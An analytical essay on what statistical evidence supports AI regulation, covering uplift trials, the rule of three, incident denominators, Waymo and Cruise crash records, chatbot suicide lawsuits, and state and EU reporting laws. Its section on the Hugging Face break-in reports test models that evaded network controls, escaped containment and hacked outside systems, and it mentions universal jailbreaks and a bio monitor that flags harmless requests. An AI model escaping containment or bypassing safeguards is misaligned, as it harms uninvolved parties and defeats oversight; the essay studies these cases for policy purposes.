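The safeguards include separate AI models that scan conversations and block a narrow range of weapons information. They also limit how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes the model harder to steal. Anthropic did not think Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, came near the threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, and presents them as descriptive results, not the outcome of a significance test.

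OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a beginner to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied its safeguards for that level of danger anyway, because earlier models had come close to it and each new one was a little better. SecureBio, an outside group, gave the model ten very hard questions, and it answered four correctly. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. A model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right about one time in 20. An OpenAI researcher whom Fortune (2025) quoted thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. In August OpenAI made the same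 decision, in almost the same words, about its next model, gpt-5-thinking.

These decisions reverse the burden of proof in an ordinary significance test, which starts by assuming no effect. Anthropic's policy at the time applied the stricter safeguards to any model that had reached the threshold and, as the company explained, to any model it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The starting assumption was therefore that a borderline model was dangerous.

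The same data can then lead to opposite decisions. Active Site's estimate of AI's effect on a typical task ranges from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold improvement. If somebody has to prove that AI helps beginners, this range does not justify any safeguards. If the company has to rule out a doubling of beginners' success, it has failed, because a doubling is well within the range. The burden of proof also affects the size of trial a company would want to pay for. A small trial suits the company when somebody else has to prove danger, because it will probably find nothing, but the company needs a large one when it has to rule danger out. By my calculation, even if AI made no difference, Active Site would have needed about 750 participants, roughly five times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling in the number who completed the core tasks.

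OpenAI did try to rule out a large effect in one of its own tests. It hired people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology and gave them two quizzes on making dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT Agent and one without. The average score was 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it on one topic, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. OpenAI tested whether the benefit was greater than 0.6 standard deviations and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. These are evidence against a benefit that large, because if the true benefit had been 0.6 standard deviations, a measured benefit this small would have occurred only about 5% of the time on the first topic and 1% on the second.

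The test does not rule out smaller gains, since the first result is compatible with an improvement of up to about 15 percentage points. The participants used the product with its safeguards switched on, so their scores are weak evidence of what the model could do without safeguards. OpenAI therefore presented the test as evidence about the safeguards.

Safeguards adopted on this basis have drawbacks. When OpenAI tested the AI monitor that reviews conversations about biology on deliberately difficult examples, it caught 84% of the dangerous ones, but about a third of the conversations it flagged were harmless. The system will therefore sometimes refuse to help biologists doing legitimate work. Both companies still released their models, though, and Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. An EPA order to test a chemical and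 a safeguard that blocks a few kinds of answer are both easier to justify on inconclusive evidence than a ban.

### What companies require now

A company that has to rule out danger will find it harder to do so as its models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its latest model had not reached a separate threshold, for automating AI research, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, rather than rely only on that judgement.

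Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when the company released Opus 4, committed it not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, replaces the fixed safety levels with a recommendation that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that, for example, individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model.

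The developer still bears the burden of proof, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet it regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. For the kind of weapons risk that led to the decision on Opus 4, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced then, and expects to satisfy its own recommendation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that being honest about such limits is better than retaining commitments that a company will not follow.

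"Strong argument" is also a vague standard, because it leaves open how large an increase in risk a developer has to exclude, and with what confidence. Anthropic recognises that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

Other developers, such as Reflection, ask whether releasing a model would add to the biological risk that existing models already pose. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection ran a small trial comparing how much its model Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped beginners write a plan. Reflection noted that the result was not statistically significant and used it as one input to its risk assessment.

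In this comparison, finding no difference would be reassuring, but a small trial is likely to find none even if one exists. Drug researchers face the same problem when showing that a new medicine is no worse than an old one. They choose in advance the largest difference they would accept, and must then show that the data exclude anything larger. AI developers could use the same method, with a regulator choosing the acceptable difference so that developers do not set their own standard.

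### No failures in n trials

Some tests do not compare two groups. Testers try a safeguard many times, count how often it fails, and often find no failures at all. The rule of three shows how much reassurance this provides. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this probability to 5%:

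(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Finding no failures in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
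| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The first two rows are for tests of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI tested the model on eight tasks in which it might have shared sensitive data by mistake and ten requests to make important decisions from sensitive personal data, and the model passed all of them. These results would not be surprising even if it failed a quarter of the time. If a product handles a million requests a day, 1,000 tests without a failure would still be compatible with 3,000 failures a day, and ruling out more than one a day would take about three million such tests. As with a p-value, the 5% is not the probability that the failure rate is higher than 3/n.

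The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the way people will use the system. Ten rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than ten different questions. Deliberate attackers are a bigger problem, because they look for the requests that get through. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, each of which could bypass the safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI fixed all seven, but an attacker who finds an eighth may succeed nearly every time, however rarely the safeguards fail for everyone else.

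### Do the tests predict behaviour in use?

Some researchers doubt that any number of tests can show that a modern AI system is safe. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that safety tests work for cars and drugs because a causal theory links the test to later use. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because slower crashes involve smaller forces. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning, the method behind current AI models. A deep learning system learns billions of numerical settings from data, and nobody chooses the features it relies on.

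Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose every dangerous request in the regulator's test contains the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A model could get a perfect score by refusing any request with that word, but still tell a child how to make a bomb if the child's request didn't include it. Researchers have found real models taking similar shortcuts, such as answering "yes" to any question that contains the phrase "Do you see a".

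The comparison with drugs is weaker than the one with cars. Doctors have used many drugs without knowing how they work, and Stanovsky and colleagues accept that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. A trial can still show how often a drug harms people like its participants, because that conclusion depends on how the researchers chose them, not on a theory of how the drug works. Similarly, a company that tests a model on a random sample of real requests can estimate how often the model fails on requests of that kind. But the company needs a theory to predict what the model will do with requests unlike those in the sample, such as those from attackers or from people who have found a new use for it.

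The objection also applies to tests that seem to show danger. Zhang found a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks, but a regulator cannot infer from this how much AI would help someone in a laboratory, and Active Site's trial suggests it may help much less. Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval of AI decisions in high-risk uses. This might prevent accidents in a hospital or a court, but it would not help when the danger comes from the person using the model.

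Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) give a partial answer in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They propose that an institution relying on an AI system should prepare a "Validity Case", a document that states exactly what the institution claims, the evidence and assumptions behind the claim, and the uses the evidence supports. The document should also state what will happen if the justification fails, such as restricting the system to narrower uses or reconsidering past decisions. Their examples are claims about people, such as an employer's claim that an applicant is lazy, based on a model's prediction that the applicant will leave soon.

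Uplift trials can also be judged on construct, internal and external validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and a quiz score is an uncertain measure of the ability to make a weapon. Internal validity is whether a study's evidence supports the relationship it reports. This is the strongest feature of Active Site's trial because participants were randomly assigned. External validity is whether the result holds for other people and circumstances. This is the trial's weakest point because its participants were beginners using models that newer ones have replaced.

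A Validity Case would show these gaps but not fill them. Mukundan and colleagues themselves point out that if two explanations fit all the observations equally well, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is right. Another thousand questions containing the word "help" would not reveal whether the toy understands danger. Testers would need different evidence, such as the toy's responses to dangerous questions without that word.

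Mukundan and colleagues also suggest that when the evidence gives only a range, the regulator should ask whether the proposed action would be justified throughout that range. Safeguards that block a few kinds of answer might be justified across almost all of Active Site's range if their drawbacks are small, while withdrawing a model would be hard to defend at the lower end, where AI does not help at all. The regulator would still have to decide how much harm a given increase in beginners' success would cause. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that nobody yet knew what level of help would be dangerous.

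## What do reported harms and incidents involving AI prove?

Once people are using an AI system, regulators can look at reported harms and incidents as well as test results. Driverless cars have crashed, families have blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, and in July 2026 AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. What such reports prove depends mainly on how often the system ran without doing harm and how often the same harm happens without the system.

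### Counting harms without counting uses

The rate of harm is the number of harms divided by the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred (the denominator). Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of denominators the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, but people may also be reporting more, detection may have improved, or use may have doubled. Suppose reported incidents involving one type of system rose from 200 last year to 400 this year. If its use rose from one billion times to four billion, the reported rate halved.

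Public databases of AI incidents count reported harms but not total uses of AI, so they can't show how often AI causes harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists thousands of harms from deepfakes, health chatbots, biased software and other causes, and the AI Incident Database is a similar collection. Both depend heavily on news reports, so they mostly contain harms that journalists noticed. A fatal crash will probably appear, but an unfair rejection by hiring software may not, because the applicant may never find out. Like any case report, an entry also doesn't establish that the AI system caused the harm.

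Santoro advises a project by the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact that is classifying types of AI incident by phase, from rare to endemic, using estimates of the rate of harm and the scale of use. To calculate a rate, the project still needs a denominator for each type, and often nobody has agreed what to count. For deepfakes, it could be the number of fake files, of people who see them, or of situations in which they could do damage. For hiring software, it should be the number of decisions that AI influenced. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but employers don't have to disclose when AI affected a decision.

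Hospitals keep better records, but the harm rate still depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Suppose 20 patients come to harm in a year at a hospital where AI systems produce 200,000 outputs, doctors respond to 10,000 AI recommendations, and 4,000 patient visits involve AI in some way. The rate is one harm per 10,000 outputs, one per 500 recommendations or one per 200 visits. Most outputs stay in the background, and hospitals don't keep the records needed to trace a patient's injury to one of them. Visits are easy to count, but counting them lumps together trivial and decisive uses of AI. Recommendations are the best measure of AI's part in care, but to count them hospitals would need to record which decisions involved AI, and most don't.

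A single average can also hide who is being harmed. Santoro therefore wants hospitals to report rates separately by race, sex, insurance status and type of treatment. He also points out that even a perfectly measured rate doesn't prove that AI caused the harm, because some patients would have suffered it anyway. Proving causation requires comparing these patients with similar patients whose doctors did not use AI.

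### How many miles are enough?

Driverless cars are Santoro's example of a technology with a usable denominator, because companies record how many miles the cars drive. Police records of ordinary crashes also provide a comparison. But serious crashes are so rare that even a very large number of miles may be too few.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. This figure follows from the rule of three and the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

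That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. By the Poisson formula, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's estimates for deaths and for the more common outcomes.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries | Miles needed, reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
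| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended simulation, pilot schemes and rules that officials revise as evidence comes in. But the largest figures apply to cars that are only a little safer than people. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of showing they were safer.

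### The record of Waymo's cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same cities. The counts below are approximate, calculated from the reductions it reports.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
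| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

The comparison includes every crash regardless of fault. Rear-end injury crashes, including those where a human driver hit a Waymo car from behind, fell by only 48%.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate for 2013, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if there were no deaths, the p-value would be about 5.2%, just short of significance. This comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and motorcycles.

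A company that publishes its own safety record has an interest in the result, and the choice of benchmark makes a large difference. Human drivers are in 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but about two in Phoenix, so Waymo compares its cars with drivers in the same areas. It also raises the human injury rate because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo warns on its safety page against comparing its cars' crash rate with the number of crashes per mile on ordinary roads. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two drivers, so that number understates how often an individual driver is in a crash.

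An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, supports the main finding. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 35% lower in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles.

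The study also shows how much work a mandatory incident database can require. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports, as well as incidents in which the automation was off or there was no real crash. This left 736 crashes on public roads, and they judged that people would have reported only 22% of these to the police. Until the definition of a crash changed in 2025, it included a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, so a fall in reports since then could be a result of the change.

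Companies have to report crashes involving their self-driving cars, but not how many miles the cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that other companies don't. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company without its mileage. The denominator problem therefore affects cars too, although regulators could fix it by requiring companies to disclose their mileage.

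### Acting after one crash, or none

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her some 20 feet at about 7 miles an hour. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, but not its permit for tests with a safety driver. The Los Angeles Times article *Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding ‘public trust’* (2023) reports that Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide.

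The crash is very weak evidence of how often Cruise's cars injured people, but it revealed a fault. According to Cruise, the car's software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact and pulled forward. Cars that run the same software would probably make the same mistake in the same circumstances, whereas other people may not be prone to a mistake that one human driver makes. A regulator could therefore infer a danger across the fleet from one crash, without knowing how often those circumstances arise.

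However, California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main grounds for the suspension, that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video from the start. A regulator can punish a company for misleading it without knowing anything about crash rates, so the case is a weaker precedent for acting on one accident than it seems.

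In November 2026, California's DMV acted on incidents that had injured nobody. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company corrected the problem, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

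The California freeway ban does not conflict with Waymo's safety record, because that record leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a comparison. Human drivers also sometimes drive into work zones, and nobody can say whether they or Waymo's cars do so at a higher rate without knowing how often each encounters a closed freeway lane. But there was evidence that an earlier repair had failed. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, told federal regulators in June of more than a dozen such incidents, and then resumed service.

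Waymo described the episodes as largely isolated, but it soon filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and another for junctions where a person is directing traffic. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* mentions a collision involving an officer who was directing traffic. The ban did not need the kind of evidence that would justify taking the cars off every road, because it was narrow and applied to a known fault, which Waymo could fix to end the ban. A full accounting of the ban's effects would also include passengers who switch to human drivers, since human drivers crash more often, at least on city streets.

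The average over 271 million miles also combines many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo points out that splitting the miles by version would reduce the study's statistical power, but an update that introduced a new fault might hardly change the combined average. Individual incidents can reveal such a fault long before it affects the crash rate noticeably.

### Chatbots and suicide

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, alleging that a chatbot had pushed him to kill himself. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case but gave them 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen it. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to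 settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* adds that Character.AI's founders were also parties to the agreement.

The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) describes the agreement as "in principle". Defendants settle for many reasons, including legal costs, bad publicity and the risk of losing, so the settlements don't establish that the chatbots caused the harm. No court decided that question in Garcia's case.

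Suicide, unlike a signature disease, has many causes and a high base rate. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 700,000 people a year die by suicide, or roughly nine in every 100,000. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At the world rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. People in despair may well confide in a chatbot, in which case many of those who died would leave distressing conversations behind. Journalists could report genuine cases every day without showing that the suicide rate had risen, just as doctors could have found thousands of women with both breast implants and connective-tissue disease without showing that implants raised the risk.

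According to the Australian Psychological Society's summary of figures published by OpenAI, about 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07%, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures have a denominator, but they measure how many users are in distress, not how many the chatbot has made worse. The conversations may have harmed some of the 1.2 million, helped others, and made no difference to the rest.

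The count is also sensitive to small errors in deciding which conversations qualify. If the method wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. The method would also miss users who hid their intentions.

To separate cause from coincidence, researchers need to know what would have happened to similar people without the chatbot. Comparing users with non-users isn't enough, because lonely or depressed people may be more likely to use a chatbot heavily. Heavy users could then have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbot helped them. JURIST reports that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. His struggles may have led him to the chatbot, the chatbot may have worsened them, or both, and a single case can't show which.

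A randomised trial would remove this problem, but if nine in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, it would need about 400,000 people, half of them without chatbots for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the suicide rate at the 5% level. Few of those told to avoid chatbots would do so for a whole year, and it would be unethical to give people a product to find out whether it makes them kill themselves. A smaller trial could measure suicidal thoughts or loneliness, which are much more common, but researchers would then have to infer the effect on deaths.

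Other study designs could provide useful evidence. Researchers could compare young people who had attempted suicide with similar young people who hadn't, and check how each group had used chatbots beforehand. If a company closed its service to minors on a known date, they could check whether emergency admissions then changed among teenagers but not adults. Evidence that harm increased with use would also help, particularly if the same person's condition worsened after periods of heavy use and improved after breaks. Chat records are dated, so investigators can often check whether signs of suicidal thinking appeared before or after heavy use began. The NIOSH researchers who studied vinyl chloride had no comparably precise record of what workers had breathed.

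Companies can run some experiments that outsiders cannot. When a company changes how its chatbot responds to people in crisis, for example, it could introduce the change for a randomly chosen half of its users first and compare what happens to the two groups. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. Those figures don't measure what happened to users afterwards. Finding that out would require health records or later interviews, which would put users' privacy at risk.

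Even without these studies, a transcript can prove that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal child to self-harm. Clinicians can judge that the reply was dangerous even if nobody can show that it changed the outcome. This may be enough to justify requiring chatbots to stop encouraging self-harm and to direct users in crisis to help. Justifying a ban on teenagers using chatbots requires evidence about chatbots' overall effect on them, because some teenagers may be getting support from chatbots that they would not get elsewhere.

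### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in to part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as driven "end to end" by an autonomous AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions without a person directing each one. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models. It did not yet know where the agent came from. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (Fortune, 2026).

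OpenAI had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. In an earlier update, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and had never meant to release it.

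One event isn't enough to estimate a reliable rate. If OpenAI had run 1,000 comparable tests, one break-in would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180. The number of comparable tests is also unclear, since it depends on which models, safeguards and tasks are counted. A regulator therefore can't use the incident to predict how many break-ins will happen next year, let alone how often products with their normal safeguards will attack other companies.

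But a single event can refute a claim that something cannot happen. The break-in proves that a model could escape an environment that a leading developer had built to contain it, and harm a company that had no part in the test. No significance test is needed, because such events would not plausibly happen if AI systems couldn't cause them. Anyone who now argues that isolating a model is enough to make a dangerous test safe has to explain what would be different next time.

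The models in this incident were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an office assistant that drafts emails would behave. The models read another company's data, but showing that AI could cause a catastrophe that kills people still requires other evidence, such as uplift trials or expert estimates. However, such models may be able to do more damage than they did here.

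Other incidents make it less likely that the break-in was a freak result of one company's arrangements. Fortune reported that the same unreleased model had already escaped from isolated test environments inside OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Three developers found the same kind of failure, which meets Hill's test of consistency. These reports don't show that such failures were becoming more common, because developers may have searched their records more carefully after the news about OpenAI, just as publicity about a drug brings in more reports of its side effects.

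Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies involved, which disclosed more over time. On 24 July Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. A week later ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) summarised a further disclosure that the attack had affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first reported. By late August Axios had reported, citing OpenAI's technical report, that its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems.

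An incident database that recorded the event in mid-July would therefore have listed a much smaller incident with no named culprit. It would probably have omitted the earlier escapes, because they had no outside victim to report them and OpenAI described them publicly only in the week it took responsibility for the break-in. Near misses of this kind are likely to be more common than break-ins, so they could provide the first usable counts, but only the developers can see them. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what its models had done and to publish their findings along with the terms they worked under.

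## What evidence do current AI rules rest on, and what do they collect?

Developers are often the only people who see the near misses inside their own companies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them to report some of what they see. The lawmakers acted on expert reports, a few deaths and forecasts of what AI might do, without a statistically significant finding that AI models cause the harms the laws address. The laws mostly require documents from developers, but in June 2026 the US government went much further and forced a company to withdraw two models, without publishing its evidence.

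### California's law on frontier models

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. He then convened experts to propose something better. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), draws on "empirical research, historical analysis, and modeling and simulations" and recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify". According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the experts used the histories of tobacco and climate change to argue for acting early, and favoured policies that generate new evidence, such as outside audits. According to Mondaq, the report also proposed an incident reporting system, modelled on those in health care and transport, that would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users.

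The tobacco comparison supports disclosure better than it supports restrictions. Cigarette companies knew more about the harm than they told the public, which is a good reason for a government to want to see what AI companies find in their own tests. But it is not evidence that AI companies have found anything comparable.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, turned part of the report into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the bill "very light-touch". The law covers frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Since 1 January 2026, these large developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever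 they release a new frontier model. About every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025).

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. As with "endanger" in the lead case, the definition applies before any harm occurs. But California never has to find that any particular model poses such a risk. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, so a company could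 comply by publishing the results of a trial too small to detect a doubling of the danger, if it described the trial truthfully.

Crossing the computing threshold isn't evidence that a model is dangerous. Tech Policy Press calls computing power "a screen, not a definition of risk", because later training can change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold. A crude threshold is tolerable when crossing it triggers only paperwork. From January 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

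Before passing the bill, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The state will therefore collect companies' accounts of their own tests. The experts' idea of verifying those accounts survives mainly in protections for whistleblowers and a ban on materially false statements.

Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The form requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It does not require the number of times the developer ran the model or the test, so the state will not have the denominator it needs to calculate an incident rate. According to the statute on Counsel Stack,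 the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the public will get only a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Readers may not be able to tell from a summary whether three incidents happened at three companies or at one.

### New York and the European Union

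The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislative leaders agreed to replace much of the text, including this ban, with provisions like California's. The revised law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

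By copying California, New York spared companies a second set of rules, but the two states' agreement adds little to the evidence because New York's final text relies on the same reasoning. If the Californian experts misjudged the danger, New York has probably repeated their mistake.

The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, its impact assessment did not cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Negotiators added the rules on "systemic risk" in 2023, when few people had used such models for more than a year. The act defines systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety, security and society, so legislators needed no record of accidents. The act presumes a model has the capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

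Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California requires a company to describe how it reduces risk and to follow that description, while the EU requires it to reduce the risk. The EU's AI Office should therefore receive test results that it can challenge, though the act does not specify a minimum study size or an acceptable error rate.

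### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows how narrow the reporting duties are. The table compares it with the kinds of harm that make an incident reportable in California and the EU.

| Law | What makes an incident reportable | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| California | Someone gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results | No known injury |
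| California | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No known harm on that scale |
| California | A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| California | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |
| EU | Death or serious harm to health | None known |
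| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not |
| EU | Breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Possible, if the models took personal data |
| EU | Serious harm to property or the environment | Depends on whether copied data counts |

California's fourth category excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI was testing hacking, so this exclusion may not apply, but lawyers could argue about whether getting around network controls is a "deceptive technique" and whether it showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

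OpenAI would have further arguments in Europe. The act's definition refers to an incident involving an AI system, and the act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never released the research model that was mainly responsible. These arguments might not hold if models already on sale also took part. OpenAI has also signed a voluntary code of practice that goes further than the act. Signatories promise an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models.

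California's gap is partly deliberate. According to the committee's analysis, one concession to opponents was to limit some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". If someone stole a copy of a leading model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computers run it, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident unless somebody was hurt. If the state hears only about injuries, it will learn of this danger too late to prevent the first one. It also could not tell whether a year with no reports meant that developers had no close calls or many.

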